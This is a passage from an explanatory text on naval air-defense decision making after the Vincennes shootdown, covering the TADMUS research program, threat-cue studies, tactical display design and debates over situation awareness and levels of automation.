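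Crist faulted the air-threat officer for not checking the altitude. Crowe replied that officers in a battle can't check every report and have to rely on their teams. But he agreed that someone should confirm a report that changes the assessment just as the captain is about to fire.

### From the inquiry to TADMUS

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study the effects of stress on crews of highly sophisticated ships, and Crist wanted battle simulations that measured how well people performed under peak loads. The Navy then set up TADMUS. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, name a second incident behind the program. In 1987 the captain of USS Stark decided that an approaching Iraqi aircraft was not a threat, and its attack killed members of his crew.

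In signal detection terms, the Stark incident was a miss and the Vincennes incident was a false alarm. After the Stark incident, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. This lowered the response criterion and may have made an accident like the Vincennes shootdown more likely.

TADMUS researchers began by watching teams at work. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe ten pilot sessions in a laboratory with six workstations that simulated an Aegis combat information center. In each scenario, aircraft or ships of uncertain intent approached and ignored warnings. Observers counted 148 errors. The most common were losing the tactical picture (33 cases) and failing to act on information from a teammate (21). In one scenario, people repeatedly gave the number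 of a neutral track when they meant a hostile one, which could lead a crew to attribute one aircraft's actions to another. Some of the errors came from unfamiliarity with the laboratory's equipment, so the total is a poor guide to error rates at sea.

### Recognizing a situation

A crew under attack doesn't have time to list the options, weigh their advantages and pick the best, as the traditional account of a good decision requires. TADMUS therefore drew heavily on the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how experienced people make decisions in their own jobs.

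Klein's team interviewed fireground commanders about more than 30 difficult incidents and examined 156 decision points (Klein, 1997, *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*). The commanders had made over 80% of their decisions in less than a minute. The team expected them to have compared at least a few options, but the commanders said they hadn't compared any.

Klein explains such decisions with the recognition-primed decision model. A decision maker first recognizes the situation as typical of some kind. The person then knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are reasonable and what people usually do in such cases. In the simplest version of the model, the person then takes the usual action.

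When the situation is unclear or something unexpected happens, the decision maker has to work out what is going on, often by building a story that explains the evidence. If two stories compete, the decision maker chooses the one that seems more consistent and plausible.

The decision maker may also imagine carrying out the usual response before acting. If it seems likely to work, they go ahead. If they see a flaw, they try to fix it, and if that fails, they consider the next most typical response. They choose the first option that seems workable, even if a better one exists.

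Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, looked for the same process on Aegis cruisers. They interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about real incidents, taking them back through each event and asking what they noticed and considered at each point. The interviews yielded 14 incidents and 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was happening. Officers seem to have spent more effort on understanding the situation than on choosing a response.

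*Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996), the main journal article on this research, reports that officers assessed the situation by matching its features to something familiar 87% of the time and by building a story 12% of the time. When they chose an action, they recognized a suitable tactic 94% of the time. The 1993 summary gives this last figure as 95%, with officers comparing options in the other 5%. If all the remaining 80 decisions were about actions, officers compared options about four times.

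These figures depend on people's memories of how they thought, and someone who briefly considered an alternative may have forgotten it. More importantly, the figures describe how officers decide, not how often they are right. The judgment on Vincennes fits the model quite well, since the crew mistook the track for an attacking F-14 and responded as they would to an attack.

### Which cues count

In *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), Liebhaber and Feher summarized a series of studies of the cues Navy personnel use to judge whether an aircraft is a threat. Participants had an average of three and a half years of air defense experience at sea. The studies identified 18 cues, but people typically used only 6 to 13 of them to judge an aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early people used it. The table lists the six most heavily weighted cues in order, alongside the information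 about Flight 655.

| Cue | Flight 655 |
|---|---|
| Origin | Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic |
| IFF mode | Mode III throughout, and one Mode II reply that probably came from elsewhere |
| Intelligence reports | F-14s at Bandar Abbas and warnings of a holiday attack |
| Altitude | Rising on the tapes, falling in the crew's reports |
| Distance from an air lane | Inside a corridor 20 miles wide, but three or four miles off its center |
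| Radar emissions | None that identified the aircraft |

As the crew understood them, the first three cues all fitted a fighter. The best evidence that the aircraft was an airliner came from cues that officers tend to look at later. The studies took place years after the accident, so they can't show that the Vincennes crew weighed the cues in this order, but they suggest why the F-14 label was so convincing.

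Speed was one of the 18 cues but not one of the top six. On a seven-point scale of threat, a speed of 250 knots near a coast added 0.2 to an aircraft's rating, and 500 knots added 1.8. Flight 655 was flying at about 380 knots, within the range of speeds that Iranian F-14s flew on patrol.

Few cues are enough on their own to tell whether a track is a threat. Hutchins and colleagues explain that officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. A change in speed can also be ambiguous, since the pilot of a low aircraft may slow down to get a better look at a target or for some innocent reason.

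People in the studies seemed to begin with a guess about the type of aircraft, which came with a set of cues to check and a range of normal values for each. Liebhaber and Feher call this set a template. An officer who thinks a track is an airliner checks a different but overlapping set of cues from one who thinks it is a fighter. Conflicting information in a single important cue often changed the threat rating, but the researchers found no sign that it made people change templates. People fitted the information into the template they already had, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation for it.

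This resembles what happened on Vincennes, where the crew kept the F-14 label even though the Mode II reply never returned. It also shows that officers can hold on to a first impression even when they aren't in combat or under extreme stress.

The researchers turned their findings into a computer program that rated threats. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people, so it captured much of how they judged threats. The researchers didn't compare its ratings with what real aircraft went on to do, so the correlation doesn't show that the program was accurate.

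### When the order of information matters

If officers fit new information into a first impression, their conclusion may depend on what they learn first. The order shouldn't matter for information that doesn't become outdated. Suppose the odds that a track is hostile are one to four. A report that is four times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one raises the odds to even. A second, independent report that is four times as likely to come from a harmless aircraft brings them back to one to four. The officer should reach the same odds if the reports arrive in the opposite order.

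Researchers can test for bias by giving people the same information in different orders. Leonard Adelman and his colleagues did this with Patriot officers in 1996, and Perrin and others studied Navy officers in 2001. Liebhaber and Feher cite both experiments as evidence that the order affected officers' judgments.

The order in which information arrives could distort an officer's judgment. The officer might interpret later information to fit what came first, or give the latest report too much weight because it is recent. Both could have happened on Vincennes, where the Mode II reply came early and the reports of a descent came last.

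On a real watch, however, the order of events sometimes matters. An aircraft that climbs and then dives is more worrying than one that dives and then climbs away, so an officer who gives extra weight to the latest altitude may be reasoning well. A judgment that changes with the order of the information is clear evidence of bias only when that order is irrelevant to the threat.

### Expertise or bias?

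Psychologists have drawn opposite lessons from findings like these. Researchers in the tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky compare people's judgments with the rules of logic and probability and find systematic errors. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to discount the rest. On this view, officers need aids and procedures that protect them from their first impressions.

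Klein argued that such findings did not seem to hold up outside the laboratory. The typical experiment gave novices an artificial task with clear goals and plenty of time, while real decision makers have experience, little time and poor information. He wanted to treat experts' strategies as the standard and to support them. TADMUS followed this approach in building a decision aid meant to match how officers already thought.

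The order experiments weaken Klein's objection because their subjects were actual air defense officers. If researchers treat whatever experienced officers do as good judgment, they also have no way to discover that those officers are wrong. But when Klein's critics show that recognition sometimes fails, they don't show that another method would do better in the four minutes that Rogers had.

After several years of trying to settle their differences, Kahneman and Klein agreed in a 2009 joint paper that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what will happen and the person has had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

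Air defense meets the first condition only in part. Airliners follow published routes and answer in predictable IFF modes, so officers can learn what normal traffic looks like. Attackers are less predictable because they have reasons to change their behavior. When Iranian F-4s threatened American forces in April 1988, for example, they didn't transmit in any IFF mode.

Poor feedback is an even greater problem. A fireground commander can see within minutes whether the water is putting out the fire. In many real incidents that Navy teams describe, an aircraft ignores their warnings, comes close and flies away. The officers usually don't learn whether the pilot was testing them, had called off an attack or had never heard the radio. An officer who wrongly suspected an attack may even conclude that the warnings worked. Klein's evidence from firefighting is therefore a weak reason to trust an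 officer's sense that a track is about to attack.

Exercises can provide the missing feedback, but only about the situations their designers think of, and attacks are usually much more common in exercises than on patrol. Fogarty suggested that some drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the right IFF codes, close to simulated hostile targets.

Officers probably have better intuitions about ordinary traffic, which they see every day, but those intuitions can mislead them too. Rogers had learned in the Gulf that airliners tried hard to stay on the center line of their corridor, which may well have been true of most of them. Flight 655 was a few miles off the line, so his experience made a harmless aircraft look suspicious.

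### Noticing that the pattern does not fit

Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman proposed a model that draws on both sides of the dispute. In their model, recognition comes first, as Klein says, but experienced officers can then check what they have recognized. They first judge whether a check is worthwhile, based on how much time they have, how serious a mistake would be and whether anything about the situation seems unfamiliar or doubtful. If a check isn't worthwhile, they act on their first impression.

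If it is, they look for weaknesses in the story that explains the track, such as a lack of evidence they would expect, a cue that conflicts with the story, or an assumption that might be false. They then try to repair the weakness by getting more information, changing an assumption or building a different story. A repair can create a new weakness, so they may have to repeat the process. For instance, if a supposed attacker is climbing, an officer might resolve the conflict by assuming that it is gaining height for a dive, but that assumption might be false.

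On this account, fitting an awkward cue into an existing template isn't necessarily a bias, because real situations rarely match a pattern perfectly and an officer who dropped every story at the first conflicting cue would never reach a decision. The mistake is to explain away one cue after another without noticing how many doubtful assumptions the story now depends on. Cohen and Freeman also used the model to design critical-thinking training for officers.

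Crowe's defense of the Vincennes crew shows how easy it is to overlook the number of assumptions an explanation needs. He argued that an attacker might transmit in Mode III as camouflage and might fly in an air corridor, and the inquiry added that an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Each point is reasonable, but the F-14 explanation needed all of them. The airliner explanation had weaknesses too, because the flight was 27 minutes late, was off the center line, and didn't answer repeated radio warnings. Counting assumptions might have made the crew less certain without showing them which explanation was true.

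They would then have needed a test to tell the two apart. A crew can turn its ship and see whether an approaching aircraft turns with it, but only one team tried this in the pilot sessions that Hutchins and Kowalski describe. Vincennes was in a gunfight and had little freedom to maneuver, but its air-threat officer could have checked the report of a descent by glancing at the altitude on his own console.

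## How should tracks be shown to the crew?

That console would have shown the officer the aircraft's altitude at a glance, but to tell whether it was rising, he would have had to look twice and remember the first number. Navy displays left a lot of this work to memory, and even experienced officers made mistakes. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that officers in laboratory scenarios remembered climbing tracks as descending and approaching tracks as moving away, and that they mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033.

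The traditional tactical display is a map covered in symbols, with a panel of numbers for whichever track the officer selects. It clearly shows where a track is and what the crew think it is. It is much worse at showing how the track is moving, what it did earlier and how good the evidence for its identity is, which an officer also needs to know when deciding whether to fire.

### What a symbol leaves out

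US warships have used the symbols of the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), an early shipboard computer system, since the 1960s. A circle means friendly, a diamond hostile and a square unknown. The top half of the shape stands for an aircraft, the bottom half for a submarine and the whole shape for a ship. MIL-STD-2525, a later standard for all the US services, uses different shapes and adds color, such as blue for friendly and red for hostile. It also has room inside the shape for an icon showing the type of craft.

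*Evaluation of symbol sets for naval tactical displays* (McFadden, Jeon and colleagues, 2008) compared the NTDS set with version B of the newer standard to help the Canadian navy choose symbols for its frigates. People searched about equally well with the two sets when both were in color. Without color, the NTDS shapes were easier to tell apart, so color seems to have made up for the newer set's less distinctive shapes. In both sets, aircraft and submarines were harder to distinguish than ships, perhaps because their symbols show only part of an outline. McFadden and colleagues also judged the newer standard's neutral symbols unsuitable for electronic displays at the recommended size. This is a serious weakness in air defense, where airliners are neutral tracks.

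Adding an icon inside the frame had little effect on how well people found a symbol, but replacing the frame with an icon made them worse at it. People recognized icons best when the icons were simple and unlike one another, and McFadden and colleagues recommended using only a few at a time.

*Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons* (Smallman, Oonk and colleagues, 2001) compared conventional symbols with small realistic aircraft and ships on flat and three-dimensional displays. People located the symbols faster and confused them less often, although realistic icons don't require anyone to learn a code. Two real aircraft can look very similar when they are a few millimeters long, while a designer can make artificial symbols as different as necessary. *Shape Coding Technique Effects on Tactical Point Symbol Perceptibility and Discriminability* (Schmidt, Branscome and Dominessy,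 1989) reports an Army experiment that gives this explanation some support. People made fewer confusions with a scheme of arbitrary shapes than with one of pictorial shapes, but the schemes also differed in their shading and added marks, so the pictures may not have been to blame. Smallman's group also designed a hybrid of symbol and realistic icon, described in *Symbicons* (2001).

Three-dimensional displays have helped people judge altitude, but they make position harder to read. In a slanted view, the same point on the screen could represent a high aircraft nearby or a low one farther away. The TADMUS designers therefore used a flat map, on which officers could locate tracks quickly and precisely, and made the three-dimensional view optional.

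With any of these choices, a symbol still assigns a track to a single category. The "unknown" symbol looks the same for a track that nobody has examined and for one that the crew have studied for several minutes without reaching a conclusion. A hostile symbol looks the same whether it is based on a single doubtful IFF reply or on several independent reports. The newer standard has intermediate categories, "suspect" and "assumed friend", but their symbols can be hard to tell from "hostile" and "friend" when symbols overlap. A crew could therefore miss the distinction on a crowded display, when they have the least time to look up the details.

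### Making the important track stand out

A ship in the Persian Gulf might have 120 to 180 merchant ships, airliners and other background contacts on its display, according to Hutchins and Kowalski. Designers can use color or flashing to draw attention to the few that matter, but both have limits. *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) describes a draft of the TADMUS display in which new alerts flickered for two seconds and then stopped. If every alert had kept flashing until somebody dealt with it, a busy officer's screen would soon have filled with flashing messages. The designers also put the color-coded alerts close to the main tactical screen, because people are less sensitive to color far from where they are looking.

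Removing unimportant tracks is more drastic. Seven of the 148 errors in the TADMUS pilot sessions were failures to clear clutter from the display, and Hutchins and Kowalski planned to have the new system show only tracks that could be of interest. The designers later dropped this plan. Officers who tried early versions wanted access to the raw data before deciding to engage, and a filter that misclassified a track as harmless would also have hidden the data needed to spot the error.

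Dimming a symbol is a compromise, since the track stays on the map. *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) tested it with 27 experienced Navy users in a simulated air defense task. Software continuously rated each aircraft's threat and dimmed the less threatening ones. Users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely than with an ordinary display, and the benefit was greatest for threats away from the center. All but two users preferred the dimmed display.

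Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft the users judged to be significant threats. They didn't fully trust the software's ratings and spot-checked them, so they worked faster while still judging the threats themselves. However, a crew might check the ratings less after months of finding them right.

Even an uncluttered map shows only the current situation. An officer who looks away to take a call can miss an aircraft that leaves its air lane, turns toward the ship or switches on a fire-control radar. To notice the change afterward, the officer has to compare the screen with a memory of it. Smallman and St. John tested undergraduates on a simplified naval air defense task. The students detected changes poorly on conventional displays and did significantly better when software detected the changes and kept a record of them. Software is well suited to this because comparing a track's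 speed now with its speed two minutes ago requires no judgment about what the pilot intends.

### The TADMUS decision support system

TADMUS researchers in San Diego tried to solve several of these problems in one display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who decide together whether to fire. Officers mostly recognize situations and only occasionally build a story to explain them, so the researchers designed parts of the display for each kind of thinking.

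They also preferred "status" displays to "command" displays. A command display shows a recommended action without the reasons, while a status display shows the facts from which the officer can work out what to do. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) cites earlier research in which status displays gave people a more accurate understanding of a system. An officer who sees only "engage" has to infer the reasons for the command before deciding whether it makes sense.

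The version that officers tested had six modules. The top half of the screen was for deciding quickly whether to shoot at a single track. The track summary listed the track's bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, with clear labels, and gave the system's assessment of whether the track was a threat.

The track profile was a side view, with altitude plotted against distance from the ship. It showed the path the track had taken, so an officer could see at once whether an aircraft had been climbing or diving. It also outlined the region from which the aircraft could release its weapons and the region the ship's weapons could reach. On the older displays, an officer had to work this out from numbers, some of which were no longer on the screen.

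The response manager sat directly below and used the same distance scale. Each planned action, such as issuing a warning or preparing the ship's self-defense weapons, had a bar running from the earliest point at which it would be useful to the latest. A pointer moved along the scale with the track. In an invented example, a warning is useful while an aircraft is between 50 and 30 nautical miles away. At 480 knots, the aircraft covers eight miles a minute, so the pointer crosses the bar in two and a half minutes. The bar changed color once the crew had taken the action. The response manager came closest to a command display, but its pointer also showed why an action was due. Busy teams in the earlier sessions had often forgotten to take defensive measures, and the response manager addressed this problem.

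The bottom half of the screen supported slower thinking. The basis for assessment module listed the evidence for an assessment, the evidence against it and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For a track like Flight 655, the evidence for a threat might have included the Mode II reply and the unanswered radio warnings, while the climb and the Mode III replies would have been listed as evidence against. To call the track a threat, an officer would also have had to assume that an attacker was deliberately flying in an air corridor. The officer could switch to the opposite assessment and see what it required. The list could also help the officer decide what to do next. For example, if calling a track a threat meant assuming that it carried a weapon, the officer might send a friendly aircraft to look.

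Next to it, the comparison to normal values module used colored squares to show whether each of eight track features fitted a typical threat or a typical non-threat. Pointing at a square brought up details such as the type of radar the aircraft was using and the missile associated with it. The officer would normally have had to ask the electronic warfare operator for this.

The last module ranked the tracks that needed attention and showed the latest alert and the next action for each. An officer could open a history of a track's earlier alerts, which served a similar purpose to the list of changes in the interruption experiments.

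### Testing it with experienced officers

Eight expert Navy teams used the system in a laboratory that simulated a combat information center. Each team ran four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the new display added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which a large number of tracks, several of them highly ambiguous, appeared in a short time. The teams had trained on both sets of displays and practiced on two other scenarios.

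Observers checked once a minute and found the officers looking at the new display 66% of the time, mostly at the top half. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5. They found the graphical modules easier to use than the ones that were mostly text.

At set times, Morrison and colleagues asked the teams which tracks were of greatest interest and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the new display, teams named significantly more of the experts' critical tracks early in a scenario and midway through. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They didn't issue more warnings or point fire-control radars at more tracks, either of which can provoke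 a pilot who means no harm.

The teams also talked less. In particular, they spent less time passing sensor data to one another, presumably because the commanding officer could now read it himself. The paper's abstract reports significantly fewer communications "to clarify the tactical situation", but in the detailed results the overall amount of clarification did not differ. A smaller share of it was about the speed, altitude, electronic signals and identity of tracks. Officers still had to ask where a track was on the map, because the new display wasn't linked to the map.

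This is good evidence that the display helped officers find important tracks sooner, but the study had only eight teams. The test for exchanges of sensor data seems to have used 16 pairs of observations, and if each team contributed two, the pairs were not fully independent. The researchers could not measure the effect of each module separately, so the results don't show whether the list of evidence, for example, changed any decisions.

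The larger problem is that the published results mainly concern hits, even though the accident that led to TADMUS was a false alarm. The teams may have taken more defensive action only because they had a lower threshold for acting, and the paper doesn't report how often they acted against harmless tracks or named unimportant ones as critical. Officers rated the basis for assessment module highly for preventing attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but this was only their opinion.

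### What the designers kept

The next version, DSS-2, put the map and the decision aids together on two touch screens. Officers had asked for this because they judge a track partly by what is around it. The designers also added an arrow showing whether a track's altitude was rising, steady or falling, and lengthened the priority list from 10 tracks to 18. They replaced the time of each alert with its age, so officers no longer had to calculate it.

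The designers dropped the comparison to normal values because officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended. This is a little surprising, because it was built for feature matching, which was thought to be how officers usually judged a situation. Even a display based on a sound theory of how people think can fail to suit them. In this case, officers may have found it easier to recognize a pattern in the track profile than in a grid of colored squares.

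DSS-2 also had problems. *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) set three targets for it: users should complete 90% of their tasks, find it at least somewhat easy to use and be at least somewhat satisfied with it. DSS-2 met only the satisfaction target. Everyone in the study enjoyed using it and thought it would be a significant step forward, so users' enthusiasm is weak evidence that they can operate a display correctly. Their difficulties would matter even more in combat, where they would have no time to search for a button.

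The Navy planned a formal test aboard a ship in 1999. That year, Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* also described a larger experiment in which eight six-person teams would use the decision aid after special training and eight others would have neither. Any advantage for the first group could have come from the training, the display or both, though five earlier teams had used the display without the training. It is unclear how far the system's ideas reached ordinary combat information centers. Schmorrow still described the system as a prototype in 1998, and there is little public evidence that the Navy ever installed the complete version across the fleet.

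### A clear picture of the wrong thing

A display like this might make a mistaken track more convincing, because a smooth path, a threat label and a row of recommended actions look like a finished judgment, while raw numbers look as if someone still has to interpret them. An officer who sees the profile, the summary and the priority list agree might count them as three pieces of evidence, even though they may all come from the same faulty data.

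The TADMUS designers knew that officers tend to hold on to a first impression, and their main safeguard was the list of evidence against each assessment. The list should work fairly well when the system has the right facts and the crew have misread them, as happened on Vincennes. The track profile would have shown the airliner climbing, and the list would have shown how much the F-14 explanation had to assume, but they would have helped only if someone had looked at them.

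The list gives much less protection when the data are wrong. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the method behind it assumes a fixed set of possible conclusions, such as threat or non-threat, and sorts the evidence among them. If "there is nothing there" isn't one of those conclusions, the display will weigh evidence about an object even when none exists. The false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 was such a case. Drawing its path neatly would only have made the track more believable. A more useful display would have shown which radar the track came from, whether any other kind of sensor had detected it and whether the two batteries' reports could have had the same cause.

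The public reviews of the Patriot incidents give few details about what was on the crews' screens. The Defense Science Board criticized the displays as part of a system designed to operate largely automatically. The crews also lacked some information, such as other units' tracks, that better symbols could not have supplied. But the crew that shot down the Tornado might have had more reason to hesitate if the display had shown the speed and altitude that led the system to classify the aircraft as a missile, next to the values expected of the missiles Iraq actually had.

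Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown suggests that the crew also needs to be shown the state of the weapon. The published reviews don't describe how the consoles displayed the operating mode, so it may have been visible to anyone who looked for it. Even so, the tactical director would have had to combine the mode, the launcher status and the presence of a missile track to see what the order to ready the launchers would do. A computer could have done that and displayed a warning, before anyone touched the launchers, that readying them would now cause them to fire.

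## What happens to operators' understanding when the machine does the work?

In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss, a trained officer understood very little of what his own weapons were about to do. A warning on the screen might have saved the aircraft, but the reason for his poor understanding would still matter. Researchers usually study such questions through situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

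### Three levels and a frozen screen

Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021), in *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, trace the idea of situation awareness to military pilots of the First World War. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley gave it the definition that many researchers now use and divided it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving relevant objects and their properties, such as an aircraft's altitude. Level 2 is understanding what they mean for the operator's goals, and Level 3 is projecting what will happen in the near future.

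Vincennes and the two Patriot shootdowns illustrate the three levels of situation awareness. The air-threat officer on Vincennes failed at Level 1 because he never looked at the altitude. The crew that shot down the Tornado failed at Level 2 because they saw the missile symbol and the lack of an IFF reply but misunderstood them. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case failed at Level 3 because he didn't foresee what his order would do.

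People don't always work through the levels in order. An officer who sees two enemy aircraft and knows they normally fly in threes may infer that a third is hiding, using Level 2 knowledge to fill in a missing Level 1 fact. Expectations also guide where people look next, so an officer who misunderstands the situation may look in the wrong place.

Endsley's best-known way of measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator about the situation at that moment. In an air defense exercise, the questions might be which aircraft are descending, which can already reach the ship with a weapon, and which will leave their air lane in the next two minutes. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's own record, so the score doesn't depend on how well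 informed the operator feels.

Nobody can freeze events during a real watch, so the method works only in simulators. It also tests memory, and an officer who can read an altitude off the console at a glance has little reason to memorize it. But an officer who wrongly believes an aircraft is diving may see no need to check, and a freeze would reveal the mistake.

### How operators fall out of the loop

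Operators who have been monitoring automation instead of doing the task themselves may take over slowly or poorly, a problem called out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. Researchers have proposed several causes, all of which could affect the same crew.

The most obvious reason operators lose understanding is that they check an automated system less often, either because their alertness declines or because they trust it. But even those who keep checking may process what they see passively. An operator who has to choose which track to engage must compare the tracks, while one who only approves the computer's choice can skip the comparison. People tend to remember what they have worked out themselves better than what they have only read.

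Automation can also take away feedback. An operator who built a track by hand from radar echoes would notice if the echoes were faint or jumping about. If software builds the track and displays a steady symbol, the operator loses a clue that the track might be false.

These problems can arise within a single watch. Operators also lose skill at tasks the machine normally does for them, but this happens more slowly. A rest break or a better display won't restore a skill that an operator hasn't used for months.

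### Better on a normal day, worse after a failure

Endsley and Esin Kiris looked for the cause in a 1995 experiment on choosing driving routes. An expert system (a program that applies rules taken from specialists) gave people different amounts of help, from none to making the whole decision, and then failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness.

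In Endsley and Kiris's laboratory experiment, people who had relied on the automated system could still report the basic facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was passive processing, which means looking at information without thinking about it. The experiment can't show much about skills that people lose over months.

Later experiments by Endsley and David Kaber gave mixed results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people had to eliminate targets moving toward the center of a display, a task somewhat like air defense. They benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but then recovered worse when it failed. However, their situation awareness was higher when the machine also chose among the options, which counts against the theory that choosing keeps people informed.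 A 2000 experiment with a simulated remote-controlled robot fit the theory better, since more automation went with lower awareness and worse recovery. In a 2004 experiment that also switched control back and forth between person and machine, the amount of automation made no clear difference to recovery.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome, then averaged the correlations. An average of +1 would mean that more automation consistently went with a higher score, and −1 with a lower one.

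| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve performance in routine operation and worsen it after a failure. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The correlations indicate how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not how much time operators lost or how many more mistakes they made, because too few of the original studies reported effect sizes.

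The experiments also disagreed more than the averages suggest. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. By contrast, all but one of the experiments on normal performance found a benefit or no effect.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared aids for analyzing information with aids that also selected an action. In these experiments, the correlation between degree of automation and normal performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation between degree of automation and recovery fell to −0.90. Onnasch's team concluded that where recovery matters, people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions.

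That advice has been influential, but the −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery from a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin laboratory of two of the meta-analysts. Laboratory studies reasonably support the general trade-off. There is much less evidence that it suddenly worsens once the machine selects the action, and in the 1999 target experiment the harm came instead from letting the machine carry out the action.

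### Professionals in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of these 18 experiments tested anyone other than students who had learned the task that day. They found little sign of the trade-off in those four. Three reported situation awareness, and more automation had no measured effect on it. But only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, included a score for recovery after a breakdown. Another tested airline pilots with a decision aid, and Onnasch's team cites it as an example of the trade-off.

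Jamieson and Skraaning had better evidence, from full-scale simulators of nuclear power plants. In slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reanalyzed several experiments. In one from 2009, the automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped it through failures. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm to performance was absent.

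Two experiments from 2002 varied how much a computer did when operators followed plant procedures. In the first, more automation made normal work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants worked alone, however, and didn't have to use the automated procedures. The second tested crews of licensed operators at four degrees of automation, starting with manual. The degree of automation had no reliable effect on how quickly or how well they handled a failure. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, but this result was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

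Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, presented a study of expert operators as a direct test of the lumberjack effect and concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had tested something other than the lumberjack effect.

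Their main complaint was that this was the wrong kind of failure to test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer helping the operators kept working. The aid is meant to help operators with such faults, so it is unsurprising if a better aid doesn't make them worse at handling them.

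They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were in a given state. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The study didn't measure normal performance, so it couldn't compare that with performance when things went wrong. With eight crews in each condition, it could also have missed a real effect. Finally, the operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. They reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, and the effect was statistically clear.

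Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of these criticisms. They said that similar methods had detected the expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory, and that their awareness measure responded to differences between scenarios. This is a fair answer to the doubts about sensitivity, but it doesn't address the problem with the valve. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether the effect holds for professionals in complex workplaces. To find out, researchers would have to give experienced crews an aid that sometimes fails, and use the freeze method or something similar before each failure.

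### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

The dispute over how to measure situation awareness matters because the term is easy to misuse. If an investigator says that a crew shot down an airliner because it had lost situation awareness, and the only evidence of that loss is the shootdown, the explanation is circular. The psychologist John Flach warned about this in 1995, the year Endsley published her definition. Endsley has used the Vincennes shootdown as an example of how poor situation awareness leads to a wrong decision.

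She answers that situation awareness is distinct from what people then decide and do. Roth and colleagues explain that her theory allows for a crew that understands everything and still chooses badly, perhaps because it misreads the rules of engagement. A crew can also misunderstand the situation and still get a good outcome by luck. Researchers can test the claim by measuring awareness before anything has gone wrong and checking whether it predicts later errors.

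This is a good answer when researchers measure awareness that way, but the 2014 meta-analysis didn't always have such data. It also counted certain errors, such as following an aid's wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. In experiments scored like that, people with less awareness make more errors almost by definition. Accident reports have the same problem. Nobody froze the screens on Vincennes to test what the crew knew, so calling the false report of a descent a loss of awareness adds little to the fact that nobody checked the altitude.

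The concept of situation awareness is more useful when it narrows down the cause. In the car experiment, people knew the facts but not what they meant, which suggested that they were processing information passively rather than simply not paying attention. An investigator who stops at "loss of situation awareness" can't tell whether the remedy is a new display, more training or a different way of sharing the work.

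Endsley and some of her critics also disagree about what her theory is. In 2015 she wrote that critics had misunderstood it. Several of them, including Gary Klein, replied that they had described the original theory correctly and that it had since changed.

### What this means for an air defense crew

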